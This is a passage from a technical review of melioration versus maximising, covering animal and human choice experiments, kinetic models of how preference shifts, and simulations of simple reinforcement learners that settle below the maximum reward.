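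*Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) treats matching and maximising as compatible descriptions of the same behaviour. On this view, a maximising account can explain the findings by assuming that animals discount delayed rewards. A pigeon that cares mostly about the next few seconds has good reason to check a key where food may already be waiting. Sims and colleagues reply that assuming severe discounting only blurs the distinction between melioration and rational choice. If we may choose the animal's goal after seeing its behaviour, almost any behaviour counts as maximising, but the animals gave up the same amount of food whichever goal we choose.

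### Vaughan's procedure

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, controlled the internality directly by making each key's reward rate depend on how a pigeon had divided its time between two keys in the previous period. In the first condition, melioration and maximisation both predicted that the bird would spend between 12.5% and 25% of its time on the right key, and it did. In the second condition, melioration predicted a move to between 75% and 87.5%, which would reduce total reward. The pigeons again spent more time on the key with the higher local reward rate. Since they had tracked the payoffs accurately in the first condition, a general failure to learn can't explain the loss in the second.

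Vaughan did not show that the effect could be reversed, or that local rates controlled choice within a session. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018) showed both in *Melioration revisited* by putting pigeons through repeated conditions. Each time the conditions changed, most of the birds moved towards the key with the higher local reward rate. Bland and colleagues conclude that pigeons will favour that key even when doing so earns them less reward overall, provided they can tell the local rates apart.

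In *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, Silberberg and Ziriax (1985) tested pigeons on Vaughan's procedure and argued for a rival explanation, *molecular maximising*, in which the bird pecks whichever option is most likely to be rewarded at that moment. A meliorating bird instead compares average reward rates over some stretch of time. Both strategies ignore how present choices affect reward rates in the next period, so both can lose reward in the same way. The dispute is more about how finely pigeons track rewards than about whether they look ahead.

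Exact matching is less general than the term "matching law" suggests. Kubanek and Snyder note that it appears consistently in tasks with two variable-interval schedules, or in tasks that resemble them. In these tasks, matching loses little or no reward. In experiments where it loses a lot, subjects tend strongly towards the locally better option, but their allocation often leaves the local reward rates some way from equal.

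### Fruit flies and the covariance rule

A fruit-fly experiment provides evidence about the mechanism behind matching. One version of Loewenstein and Seung's covariance rule compares each reward with the reward the animal expected. Another compares the activity of sensory neurons with its own average. Both produce matching. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* reports tests of these rules in flies that chose repeatedly between two odours in a Y-shaped arena. The reward was a pulse of light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. Once a reward became available, it stayed available until the fly collected it, as on an interval schedule. The reward probabilities changed every 80 choices. The 18 flies matched approximately, with slight undermatching.

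Matching and maximising don't conflict in this task, because rewards wait to be collected, which makes it worthwhile to visit both odours. The experimenters then removed the comparison with expected reward by using light to activate the flies' dopamine neurons directly, which gave the same signal for every reward, expected or not. Simulations predicted that this would weaken matching, and matching was much weaker in a group of 26 flies. In a simpler task, where one odour had an 80% chance of setting up a reward and the other 20%, flies rewarded through their sugar neurons learned to prefer the better odour, while flies rewarded through their dopamine neurons showed no significant preference.

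Weak stimulation of the dopamine neurons could have produced the same result, so the experimenters tested both kinds of stimulation in a different arena and found that they produced similar learning. A covariance rule also predicted the choices of the 18 flies better, on average, than a rule without expectation. The rule without expectation did better for some flies, and these tended to depart further from matching. The evidence supports a covariance rule based on expected reward in one part of the fly brain, though the experimenters acknowledge that more complex rules could also fit the data.

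The fly paper also offers an explanation for undermatching, taken from Iigaya and colleagues. An animal that estimates expected rewards over a long period carries old experience into new conditions, and this biases its choices. Iigaya and colleagues (2019) argue that such departures from matching can increase the total reward an animal collects when payoffs keep changing, because a longer memory gives steadier estimates. Undermatching can thus reflect useful learning, even though it looks like an error under the matching law.

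### A delay game for people

People have shown the same weakness in a game with two keys. In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues summarise, 17 people had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. Each press of either key paid two cents, and then the player had to wait before pressing again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key than after the other, but both waits grew with the share of the player's last ten choices that went to the quicker key. Players knew they should make as many choices as possible, but nobody told them how the waits worked. They had 100 practice choices before the game began.

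The 1993 experiments reused this structure, with published formulas. If r is the share of the last ten choices given to the quicker key, the wait is 2 + 4r seconds after the quicker key and 4 + 4r after the slower one. Pressing the quicker key saves two seconds immediately but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, or four seconds in all. A player who always presses it waits six seconds each time, while one who never does waits four. The first player therefore earns 67% as much as the second, the same percentage the 1986 summary gives for pure melioration.

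None of the 17 players in the 1986 game maximised. All but one chose the quicker key more often than the slower one, and more than 40% chose it at least 90% of the time. Choosing the slower key every time would have been best even for a player who gave the later waits only slightly more than half their true weight. For a REINFORCE learner with a fading trace, the equivalent threshold is a decay factor of about 0.87. The internality was large and arrived within ten choices, but most players behaved as if they had barely noticed it.

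### Six games with a money machine

Herrnstein and colleagues studied what made people take such effects into account. In most of their 1993 games, the player saw a "money machine" on a computer screen, with two hoppers that dropped coins. The players were students and other volunteers, who earned roughly $10 for up to an hour's work. A consistent maximiser typically earned about 50% more than a consistent meliorator.

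The researchers used a *melioration index* to compare games with different best allocations. The index is 1 when a player's share of choices is at the melioration point and 0 when it is at the maximising point. The table gives averages from late in the paid part of each game, with the two versions of the third experiment in one row.

| Experiment | Players | What varied | Melioration index |
|---|---|---|---|
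| 1. Coin value, both options decline together | 64 | Internality lasts 6 or 20 choices | 0.17 or 0.31 |
| 2. Coin value, options move in opposite directions | 16 | Internality lasts 6 or 20 choices (first session) | 0.47 or 0.73 |
| 3. Constant gap between the options | 44 | Choices affect coin value or delay | 0.31 or 0.78 |
| 4. Delay, constant gap, coins earned | 64 | Internality lasts 3 or 10 choices | 0.46 or 0.85 |
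| 5. Delay, constant gap | 36 | No hint, medium hint or strong hint | 0.86, 0.73 or 0.40 |

Payoffs depended on a player's last N choices, where N is the length of the internality. In every experiment that varied N, a larger N moved players towards melioration. A larger N spreads the same total effect of a choice over more later choices, so each one shows less of it. In the first experiment, choosing one of the options lowered the payoffs of both, and players improved as the game went on. In the second, choosing an option lowered its own payoff and raised the other's, which made the trade-off harder to see. Players came closer to melioration than in the first experiment, although the effect of a longer internality disappeared in the second session.

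In the fourth experiment, even an internality that lasted three choices, or about 15 seconds, left players near the middle of the scale. The everyday cases that melioration theory is meant to explain, such as overeating or overwork, involve much longer delays.

**The kind of reward.** In the third experiment, some players controlled the value of each coin and others controlled how long it took to fall. Both versions had the same incentives. In the coin-value version, the better-looking option paid 0.3 cents more immediately but cost 0.6 cents over the next ten choices, and a player who always chose it earned two-thirds of the maximum. Players mostly took the effect on later choices into account when they saw a number in cents, but not when they had to judge a delay. During the first session, the coin-value players moved towards maximising and the delay players moved away from it, so practice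 alone did not make people better at maximising.

Impatience might explain the difference, since players have to sit through a delay but spend the money later. The fourth experiment tested this by having players lose a cent for every coin that fell. Players now wanted coins to fall slowly, and because of the internality they had to choose the coin that fell faster to achieve this, so impatience would have helped them. They maximised slightly more when losing coins, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Impatience seems to be a small part of the explanation, and difficulty in working out the consequences seems to be a larger part.

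**Instructions.** The fifth experiment used the delay game with three groups of 12. One group received no hint. Another was told that repeated choices might change the speed of both options (the medium hint). The third was told which option would speed up both payoffs if chosen repeatedly, and which would slow them down (the strong hint). The strong hint cut the melioration index from 0.86 to 0.40, but only three of the 12 players who received it came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. In the medium-hint group, the share of choices going to the worse option rose from 0.58 in the first two-thirds of the session to 0.73 in the last third.

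Several of the players who meliorated said they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time, and did not realise that this was the least efficient strategy. Some players who had received hints described a sensible rule afterwards, although they had chosen badly on more than a quarter of the late trials. When the researchers asked players why they had ignored the instructions, some said they hadn't fully believed them, or had come to doubt them after seeing the results of their choices.

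An index near 0.5 is hard to interpret because random choices can produce it. In the first experiment, many players facing the longer internality split their choices about evenly. The strongest evidence for melioration therefore comes from the three groups who played the delay game with a constant gap and no hints, whose indices were 0.78, 0.85 and 0.86.

In those games, however, the local rates never become equal. One option always looks better by the same amount, so a meliorating player ends up choosing it all the time. This meets the definition of matching only trivially, as always choosing a single option does. To equalise local rates, a player has to settle at a particular mix of options, and there is less evidence that people do this than that they follow the better local payoff. In the second experiment, several players facing the longer internality came close to that mix. In the third,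 players whose options had equal local rates at an intermediate mix averaged close to an even split, under both kinds of reward.

### Cues that reveal the hidden state

A player in these games cannot see the share of recent choices that sets the payoffs. Sakai and Fukai's theory implies that seeing it could help. In the first money-machine experiment, half the players saw an arrow whose position showed this share, but nobody told them what the arrow meant.

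On a corresponding maximisation index, where 1 means exact maximising, players averaged 0.85 with the arrow and 0.77 without it when the internality lasted six choices. When the internality lasted twenty choices, they averaged 0.67 both with and without the arrow. The overall effect of the arrow was not statistically significant. Players may have ignored it, or followed it without seeing how it related to the coins.

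Sims and colleagues review later studies, by Gureckis and Love (2009) and others, in which clearer perceptual cues to the state of the task helped people maximise. One such cue is a row of indicator lights that shows how many recent choices went to the option that is better in the long run. The lights help the player distinguish situations that would otherwise look the same and learn how much reward each option gives in them, without changing the payoffs or indicating which option to choose. This supports the idea that people often meliorate because they can't identify the state, and not only because they prefer immediate rewards.

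Other findings are harder to classify as lack of information or lack of patience. Sims and colleagues report that people meliorate more when they do a memory task at the same time, which points to limited mental capacity. They also report more melioration among people recovering from drug addiction and people who score higher on impulsivity. Impatience could explain the last two results, but Sims and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may instead choose more erratically, which makes the long-run payoffs harder to learn.

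### Is melioration a rational response?

Sims and colleagues use this idea to defend melioration. A researcher who knows the payoff formula can see that a player is losing money, but the player has to discover the formula from a limited number of choices. They argue that if the evidence a player has seen favours melioration, we shouldn't call the player irrational for meliorating.

Twelve students each made 800 choices in a task called the Harvard game. Each choice paid either two cents or nothing. If n of the last ten choices went to the long-run better option, that option paid with probability (2/3)(n/10), and the other with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10). The worse option's probability of paying on the current choice was therefore always higher by 1/3. But choosing the better option raised the probability of payment on each of the next ten choices by 1/15, for a total expected gain of 2/3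 of a payment. Someone who always chose the better option could expect $10.67, against $5.33 for someone who never did.

The students chose the better option 46.4% of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven of the 12 significantly favoured the worse option, and three significantly favoured the better one. The group's average choices did not change significantly over the session.

Sims and colleagues then built a computer model of an ideal learner, which revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The model has to work out three things:

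1. how many past choices affect the payoff, starting with equal belief in every number from zero to ten
2. which sequences of past choices are equivalent
3. how often each option pays in each group of equivalent sequences.

There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, and the learner doesn't know at the start that only the number of better choices matters.

The researchers fed the model each student's choices and rewards. For about half the students, the evidence from the first 400 trials led the model to rank pure maximisation as the worst strategy. The model also predicted which students would later choose the better option more often, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the experiment. When the model played by itself, its objective was to maximise total reward, but it favoured the worse option, as most of the students did.

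People who divide their choices between two options rarely choose the better one for long enough to see that maximising earns more. Someone who chooses by coin flip picks the better option ten times in a row about once in 1,024 trials, so they may never do so in a game of 800 trials. The worse option also looks better at every mix they do experience. With evenly divided choices, the model needed more than 20,000 trials to learn that maximising was better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the better option 75% of the time did not solve the problem, because the worse option then gave a reward almost every time the model tried it.

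Long runs of the same choice helped the model learn. When the researchers made it repeat its previous choice 75% of the time, it learned the payoffs accurately within roughly the number of trials the students had. A player who repeats choices this often chooses the better option ten times in a row on nearly 4% of trials, or about 30 times in a game of 800. A person could test the options more directly by pressing each button 60 times in a row and ignoring the first ten results. The remaining 50 presses would be expected to yield about 33 rewards from the better option and 17 from the worse one.

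The defence therefore depends heavily on how the learner explores. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that they don't ask whether people explore as well as they could, but point out that nothing in the game suggests trying long runs. They also gave their model starting beliefs that put no special weight on the true payoff structure. People tend to expect simple increasing relationships between quantities, and a learner with that expectation might solve this game faster than the model did.

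The players who received the strong hint in 1993 provide a demanding test of the argument. The hint described the effect of choosing an option repeatedly, which gave them a reason to try long runs. Each player's recent choices fully determined the delays, so chance played no part in the payoffs. No wait lasted more than eight seconds, so the five minutes of practice allowed at least 37 choices, enough to try each option fifteen times in a row and compare the waits. The model needed 20,000 trials in the Harvard game, but that doesn't excuse a failure to learn under these conditions.

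Melioration fell sharply after the hint, which suggests that ignorance caused much of it, as Sims and colleagues would expect. But nine of the 12 players still didn't come close to maximising. Sims and colleagues simulated partial instructions by giving their model the information that the number of recent better choices affected the payoff, but not how many choices counted. The model then learned faster, but still needed several thousand trials in the Harvard game before its errors approached zero. This helps explain why players given a hint may still play imperfectly when rewards are random. It explains less about players whose delays were predictable, or who could state a good rule but didn't follow it.

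Another defence of matching is that finding something better takes effort. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) describes simulations of 1,000 choice situations with variable-interval rewards and two to ten options. A matching learner obtained 86.7% of the possible gain after evaluating the options once, while a maximising learner needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well. A learner that always took the option with the highest estimate obtained only 54.1%. This is a good argument for matching on interval schedules, where matching loses little reward. It doesn't apply to the delay game or the Harvard game, where pure melioration loses a third or a half of the available reward.

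Whether more training would stop an artificial learner from meliorating depends on whether the cause is too little evidence or the learning rule itself. The ideal learner in Sims and colleagues' model would eventually find the better strategy in the Harvard game, and an AI system in training may make far more than 20,000 choices. But a REINFORCE learner with no memory of earlier choices would keep favouring the locally better option however many times it played.

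## Kinetic models of how choice shifts

Melioration describes which way a learner's choices shift and where they settle, but not how quickly they shift. The speed matters for a system whose engineers stop training after a fixed number of steps. In *The kinetics of choice*, Myerson and Miezin (1980) proposed a *kinetic model* of the speed and course of the shift. Each reward moves some behaviour towards the option that produced it, and the amount moved depends on how much behaviour is still on the other option. The shift therefore slows as less behaviour is left to move, much as a reversible chemical reaction slows as its starting substance is used up.

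Let p be the share of behaviour on option 1, and let I₁ and I₂ be the rewards per minute that the animal obtains from each option. With k for the fraction of the remaining behaviour that one reward moves, the model is

dp/dt = k[I₁(1 − p) − I₂p]

If k = 0.02, a reward from option 1 moves 2% of the behaviour still on option 2. The change stops when I₁(1 − p) = I₂p, so that p/(1 − p) = I₁/I₂, which is the matching law.

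### Interval and ratio schedules

We can make predictions from the equation only if we know how behaviour affects the rewards obtained. Myerson and Miezin therefore combined it with *feedback functions*, which give the reward rate that each response rate produces.

On an interval schedule, the average time between rewards is the average wait for a reward to become available plus the average wait for the next peck. This is exact if pecks come at random times and there is no changeover delay, and *feedback functions for reinforcement* (2016) sets the same conditions for its formula. On a schedule that offers an average of at most one reward a minute, a bird that pecks ten times a minute gets 0.91 rewards per minute, and one that pecks 60 times a minute gets 0.98. I₁ and I₂ therefore stay nearly constant as long as the bird keeps visiting both keys. If they are 1.5 and 0.5 rewards per minute,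 the bird settles at p = 0.75. With k = 0.02, the gap between p and 0.75 halves about every 17 minutes.

On a ratio schedule, rewards rise in proportion to the work. If R₁ and R₂ are the local reward rates, then I₁ = pR₁ and I₂ = (1 − p)R₂, and the equation becomes

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

This is the *logistic* equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. Change is fastest at an even split and slows near either extreme. The log odds of choosing option 1 rise at the constant speed k(R₁ − R₂).

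The simplest melioration rule instead makes preference change at a speed proportional to the difference in local rates alone, dp/dt = m(R₁ − R₂). On two ratio schedules that difference is fixed, so preference shifts at a constant speed until the learner abandons the worse option. Suppose a pigeon pecks 40 times a minute, and one peck in 20 produces a reward on the first key and one in 40 on the second. The local rates are two rewards per minute on the first key and one on the second. The table uses 50-minute sessions, with k = 0.02 and m = 0.005 so that both rules give the same speed at an even split.

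| Sessions | Kinetic, from 50% | Difference rule, from 50% | Kinetic, from 10% | Difference rule, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 75% | 23% | 35% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 69% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

After one session from an even start, the two rules differ by only two percentage points. The difference becomes clearer later, when only the kinetic learner slows down.

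### Myerson and Hale's pigeons

Myerson and Hale (1988), in *Choice in Transition*, tested these predictions in two experiments. In both, pigeons first chose between two variable-interval schedules.

In Experiment 1, the researchers then replaced both schedules with variable-ratio schedules. The birds' preference followed a logistic curve that flattened as it rose, as the kinetic model predicted and melioration did not.

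In Experiment 2, the birds moved to extinction, where neither key produced reinforcers. The kinetic equation predicts no change in preference, because I₁ and I₂ are both zero. A bird may peck less over time, but it should divide its pecks between the keys in the same proportion. Preference did stay stable, and Myerson and Hale count this against melioration too.

They also found support for the kinetic model's predictions about switching, which the simple melioration rule does not address. Myerson and Miezin had based a second version of the model on the rates at which an animal leaves each option. It correctly predicted that the sum of the two leaving rates stays constant as preference changes. If the sum is ten per minute, an animal that splits its time evenly switches five times a minute, and one that spends 90% of its time on one option switches 1.8 times. Myerson and Miezin reported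 this decline in switching as well.

However, a constant sum is weaker evidence than it looks. A learner that chooses option 1 with probability p, independently of its previous choice, leaves option 1 with probability 1 − p and option 2 with probability p. These probabilities sum to one for any value of p, regardless of the rule that set it.

### What a defender of melioration can reply

The best reply is that melioration never fixed the speed. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* states the theory as the replicator equation, which for two options comes to

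dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

With η = k, this is the kinetic equation for ratio schedules. The two equations agree for every other schedule too, because I₁ = pR₁ follows from the definition of a local reward rate. Melioration in this form therefore predicts the logistic curve in Experiment 1 as well as the kinetic model does. The pigeons' behaviour contradicted only the assumption that a given difference in local rates always moves preference by the same amount.

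That assumption was doubtful anyway, because a straight line has to stop abruptly at 100%, and an animal that keeps sampling the worse key never reaches 100%. In the simplest network that the paper analyses, η is constant, and each reward moves p a fixed fraction of the way towards the option that produced it. This rule is called *linear reward-inaction*, and machine-learning researchers also use it.

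The drawback of this reply is that η may also vary with the choice probabilities, so melioration predicts only the direction of change. Any smooth approach to the better ratio schedule would fit that prediction.

Extinction is harder to judge because the prediction depends on the learner's memory. If local rates on both keys fall to zero immediately, they are equal, and even the simple rule predicts stable preference. But suppose the bird averages over its last 30 pecks on each key and gives 75% of its pecks to the left. Its remembered rewards on the left disappear after about 40 total pecks, while those on the right last for about 120. The right key would look better for a while, and preference should shift towards it. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that melioration does not specify the period over which a learner calculates local rates. A defender of melioration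 can therefore choose a period that fits the stable preference, but only after seeing the result.

### The resting point stays the same

The kinetic equation is the same as the replicator equation, so a kinetic learner also stops shifting its choices when local reward rates are equal, and it earns less than the maximum wherever matching does. The equation has no term for the effect of present choices on later payoffs. In the Sakai and Fukai task used earlier, the learner settles at the matching point, p = 0.75.

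The model does change how long the learner takes to get there. With k = 0.02, a learner that starts with 1% of its choices on option 1 needs on average about 330 choices to reach p = 0.25, where reward is highest, and about 620 more to reach p = 0.70, where reward has dropped to 0.29. The difference rule, again with m = 0.005, needs about 100 choices for the first stretch and 580 for the second. An experimenter who tested the kinetic learner after 330 choices would find it earning the maximum for a fixed mix and might conclude that it maximises. An engineer who saved the best-scoring version of the policy would keep that version, so users would never experience the later decline.

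### Rats that adapt quickly

Other evidence comes from learners that change faster than a gradual rule seems to allow. Gallistel and colleagues (2001) studied rats that pressed two levers for rewarding brain stimulation on variable-interval schedules. In the part of the experiment reanalysed by Neiman and Loewenstein (2013) in *Covariance-Based Synaptic Plasticity in an Attractor Network Model Accounts for Fast Adaptation*, six rats each had 20 two-hour sessions. The ratio of the two schedules' reward rates ranged from 9:1 to 1:9 and changed without a signal once per session, at a random moment in the middle 80 minutes. By one estimate, the rats adapted as fast as an ideal statistical detector of such changes could. Gallistel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that preference shifts in small steps.

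In the kinetic model, a larger k makes the learner adjust faster but also makes its allocation more erratic. On interval schedules, the source of each reward depends little on the learner's preference, so p becomes a running average of where recent rewards came from. After a change, the learner needs about 34 rewards to close half the gap at k = 0.02 and three at k = 0.2. With equal schedules, the same increase in k raises the standard deviation of p from 0.05 to 0.17.

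Neiman and Loewenstein proposed a model in which small changes in the brain produce large changes in behaviour. It has two groups of neurons, one for each lever. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other, so one is always much more active, and the rat stays at that group's lever until random noise makes the other group more active. Rewards change the inputs to the groups through the covariance rule, so the rat stays longer at one lever and leaves the other sooner.

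The average stay at a lever grows exponentially with the depth of its valley. Suppose a small change in the inputs doubles the average stay at one lever and halves it at the other. A rat that had divided its time evenly now divides it 4:1, and a second change of the same size makes it 16:1. The model reproduced both the rats' matching and their rapid adaptation, though Neiman and Loewenstein fitted the noise level separately for each rat and session, which gave the model considerable flexibility to fit the data. Still, the model shows that a learner's behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in its parameters.

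Neiman and Loewenstein's model and Myerson and Miezin's account predict different lengths of stay. As preference changes, the product of the two average stays remains constant in Neiman and Loewenstein's approximate formulas, while the sum of the two leaving rates remains constant in Myerson and Miezin's account. Suppose an animal with no preference stays four seconds on average at each lever. At a 9:1 preference, a constant product gives average stays of 12 and 1.3 seconds, and a constant sum gives 20 and 2.2 seconds. Both models predict the same allocation, but researchers could tell them apart using records of individual stays.

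Matching loses little reward on the schedules in this experiment, so the rats' speed is no evidence about how they would behave where matching loses a lot.

### A rule with a different resting point

Some models of how choice shifts do not converge on matching. In *Probabilistic choice*, Horner and Staddon (1987) studied animals that chose between options with probabilistic rewards. They concluded that a reward changes choice probability by the same absolute amount whichever option produced it, and that the same is true of a failure to get a reward. They also found that the ratio of these two effects is constant under fixed conditions. A model with these properties is called *ratio invariance*.

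Let a be the size of the change after a reward, towards the chosen option, and b the size of the change after an unrewarded choice, away from it. With R₁ and R₂ as rewards per choice, the learner can rest at a mix of both options only if

p[aR₁ − b(1 − R₁)] = (1 − p)[aR₂ − b(1 − R₂)]

Equal local rates generally don't satisfy this condition unless p is one half. If a = 9b and the options give a reward on 5% and 2.5% of choices, the learner settles on choosing the better one 60% of the time. If they give a reward on 50% and 25% of choices, each bracket is positive, and the learner ends up choosing one option exclusively. That can be the worse option if the learner starts out choosing the better one less than 27% of the time. Horner and Staddon call this kind of behaviour *satisficing*, meaning staying with an option that is good enough.

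This changes the answer about suboptimal resting points, but the new resting points are not reliably better. In the Sakai and Fukai task, a learner with a = b settles at p ≈ 0.63 and earns 0.33 per choice, more than a matching learner. With a = 9b, a learner that starts at an even split settles at p ≈ 0.88 and earns only 0.13. Neither learner accounts for the internality. The outcome depends on how strongly unrewarded choices push the learner away from the option it chooses most.

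Work on pigeons gives some support to rules of this type, in which unrewarded choices matter. Mazur (1992), in *Choice behavior in transition*, found that several well-known models did not account well for how preferences develop. His results fit well with a simple model in which reward strengthens each response and lack of reward weakens it, independently of the other response.

Staddon (2014), in *On Choice and the Law of Effect*, proposes a model in which only the stronger of two responses occurs, and the weaker one keeps its strength until it occurs again. Two animals with the same current preference can then react differently to new payoffs because their histories differ. The kinetic equation rules this out because p alone determines what happens next.

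### Matching as an adaptation to interval schedules

*The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) goes further by removing overall reward rates from the mechanism. In this model, the animal decides whether to stay or switch using only the time since its last response, its "active time". The argument starts from the probability that an interval schedule has a reward waiting. If the schedule sets up a reward every λ seconds on average, that probability is 1 − e^(−t/λ) after t seconds without a visit.

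Suppose one key sets up a reward every 20 seconds on average and the other every 60. A bird has just pecked the richer key, and it last pecked the poorer one 12 seconds before that. For the next six seconds, a peck at the poorer key is more likely to give a reward, and after that a peck at the richer key is. So a bird at the richer key does better to switch after a short pause and stay after a long one. The model assumes that the bird follows this rule of thumb because it can't keep track of both intervals.

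Data from three kinds of experiment fit the assumption. Pigeons at either key were most likely to switch after short active times, and at the richer key the probability of switching mostly fell as active time grew. The model accounted for four sets of findings, including matching and the fine pattern of switches. Melioration, simulated with three different averaging windows, accounted for fewer.

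On this view, matching on paired interval schedules comes from a rule that exploits those schedules, and does not necessarily reflect a general tendency to equalise reward rates. But the model covers only settled behaviour on such pairs. On a ratio schedule, the time since the last response carries no information about reward, so the model does not explain why animals sacrifice food, or people sacrifice money, on mixed interval and ratio schedules. Its author also concludes that several variables control choice, rather than a single mechanism.

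Psychologists have not settled which account is right. In their editorial *Choice Studies in Transition*, Jozefowiez, McDowell and Staddon (2010) wrote that researchers had not yet agreed on models of how choice changes or fully established the basic facts.

### What to record while a learner trains

An experimenter can read an artificial learner's choice probabilities directly and restart its training from any point, which makes the accounts easier to distinguish than they were with pigeons.

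**The shape of the curve.** When two options have fixed payoffs, a kinetic learner's log odds of choosing the better one rise linearly. In the pigeon example above, the learner takes 2.2 sessions to go from 50% to 90% on the better key, and 4.6 to reach 99%. Under the difference rule, it takes 1.6 and 2.0 sessions. A REINFORCE learner with no memory of earlier choices, set to the same starting speed, takes 3.3 and 27 sessions, because its updates shrink even faster near the extremes. The late part of training is therefore the most useful for telling these models apart. Starting from a strong preference for the worse option also helps, because it shows the whole S-shaped curve. In *Choice behavior in transition*, Bailey and Mazur started their four pigeons from roughly equal choice, which leaves out the slow first half.

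**Training without reward.** If the experimenter sets every reward to zero, a kinetic learner and the REINFORCE learner both keep their preferences. A stateless Q-learner returns to an even split between the two options as both of its estimates fall to zero. A simple actor-critic learner moves part of the way toward an even split, because every choice earns less than the critic's estimate until that estimate reaches zero.

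The experimenter can bring two copies of a learner to the same preference p, one after brief training and the other after long training, and then reverse the payoffs. If the copies adapt at different speeds, a one-variable equation is not enough to describe them.

None of these tests contains an internality, so they don't show whether the learner would give up reward. An experimenter can test this by disturbing a settled learner in a task that has one. Baum (2010), in *Dynamics of Choice*, describes choice as a feedback system that returns towards a steady state after a disturbance. In the Sakai and Fukai task, the experimenter could move a learner from p = 0.75 to p = 0.25, which raises its reward from 0.25 to 0.45 per choice, and then let training continue. A learner that had merely been stuck should stay near the better mix, whereas a kinetic or meliorating learner would go back to p =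 0.75 and lose the extra reward.

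## Tests on simple artificial learners

Experimenters who write both the learner and the task can calculate the matching and maximising points in advance, then train the learner until its behaviour stops changing. Sakai and Fukai did this with the two-option task from the worked example. In that task, matching is at p = 0.75 and earns 0.25 per choice, while the best fixed mix is at p = 0.25 and earns 0.45.

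### Five rules on one task

None of the five learning rules tested kept a record of the previous choice. Two were the simple actor-critic and stateless Q-learning. The third, the *direct actor*, is a policy-gradient rule much like REINFORCE without a trace. The fourth, *local matching*, gives each option a share of choices equal to its share of recent rewards. The fifth implements melioration literally, by estimating both local reward rates and moving p in proportion to the difference between them.

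Every rule except Q-learning settled at the matching point, as the proofs predict. This happened at an ordinary learning rate of 0.05, although some of the mathematics assumes very slow learning.

Sakai and Fukai ran Q-learning with the choice sharpness κ set to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If learning were very slow, the learner with κ = 32 would settle near p = 0.71 and earn about 0.28. In the simulation it ended up choosing only option 2, which earns 0.40. At κ = 32, a learner whose estimate for option 1 falls 0.2 below its estimate for option 2 tries option 1 about once in 600 choices, so it rarely gets to correct the estimate. With the same gap at κ = 4, it would try option 1 in 31% of choices.

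The stuck learner earned more than the four matching rules, and nearly the maximum for a fixed mix, but only because it had stopped exploring.

### What missing information costs

In a harder task, the probability of reward depends on the present choice and the two before it.

| Previous two choices, older first | Reward probability, option 1 | Reward probability, option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
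| 1, 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy repeats the sequence 1, 1, 2, 2 and earns 0.9 per choice. A learner needs to know its last two choices to produce this sequence. Sakai and Fukai trained one actor-critic learner with that information, one that knew only its last choice, and one with no state. The learner with full information reached the maximum. Each of the other two earned less than the best policy possible with the information it had.

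The payoffs allow us to calculate how much less.

| What the learner knows | Reward at the actor-critic's resting point | Best possible with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.604 | 0.638 |
| Last choice | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Last two choices | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The learner with no state starts by choosing evenly, which is almost the best fixed mix. Training then raises its share of option 1 to 61% and lowers its reward by about 5%. The learner whose state is its last choice loses only about 1%. Once training settles, it repeats its previous choice 24% of the time, but it would earn more by repeating option 1 about 12% of the time and option 2 about 16%.

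In this task, the stateless learner falls short of 0.9 mostly because it lacks information, and only slightly because it follows the matching rule. Replacing the rule with a true maximiser would gain it 0.034 per choice, whereas giving it its last choice as an input would gain it 0.158. The pattern is reversed in the original task, where a stateless maximiser gains 0.20 over a matching learner and adding the last choice as an input gains a further 0.15. The reward lost by matching therefore varies greatly even between two small tasks of the same type.

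### Longer credit without better information

An eligibility trace can also make up for a missing state, and a recent simulation tested this in isolation. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, used three pairs of symbols in a shuffled order. In the pair A and B, choosing A earned an immediate reward. In the pair C and D, neither choice did, but choosing C earned a reward that arrived when the pair E and F later appeared. Between one and five trials, three on average, separated the choice of C from its reward.

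They ran actor-critic learning and Q-learning 200 times per setting, with 480 trials in each run. When the trace was multiplied by 0.01 after each trial, both algorithms learned to choose A but not C. When it was multiplied by 0.5, both algorithms also learned to choose C. After three trials, a choice keeps an eighth of its weight at 0.5 but only a millionth at 0.01.

Both traces used a discount factor of 0.5, so even the learners with short traces gave some weight to future reward. This weight didn't help them, because their state was the pair on the screen, and choosing C did not change which pair came next. One-step bootstrapping without a state fails for the same reason.

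This task does not test matching, because choosing C loses no reward compared with choosing D. Nothing in the task would lead a learner with a short trace to prefer either, whereas an internality like the one in Sakai and Fukai's task would bias it towards the worse option. Hirata and colleagues also included one setting with very slow learning and another with almost random choice, and in neither did the learner come to choose any symbol more often within the 480 trials.

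Forty people tried the same task without instructions, and they chose C 49.5% of the time. Nine met the researchers' criterion for preferring C, but eight met the same criterion for D, so chance may explain some of the successes. When the researchers explained the task's structure to ten new people, all ten learned to choose C.

An artificial learner can also discover a delayed effect through exploration, if its state includes the relevant information. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) describes a service task in which an agent's choice of service mode affects how many customers arrive later. The paper reports averages over 200 simulations. The baseline agents never left the slow mode. An optimistic Q-learning agent, which assumes that untried choices are good until it has evidence otherwise, eventually learned that its choices affected arrivals and earned more.

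### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

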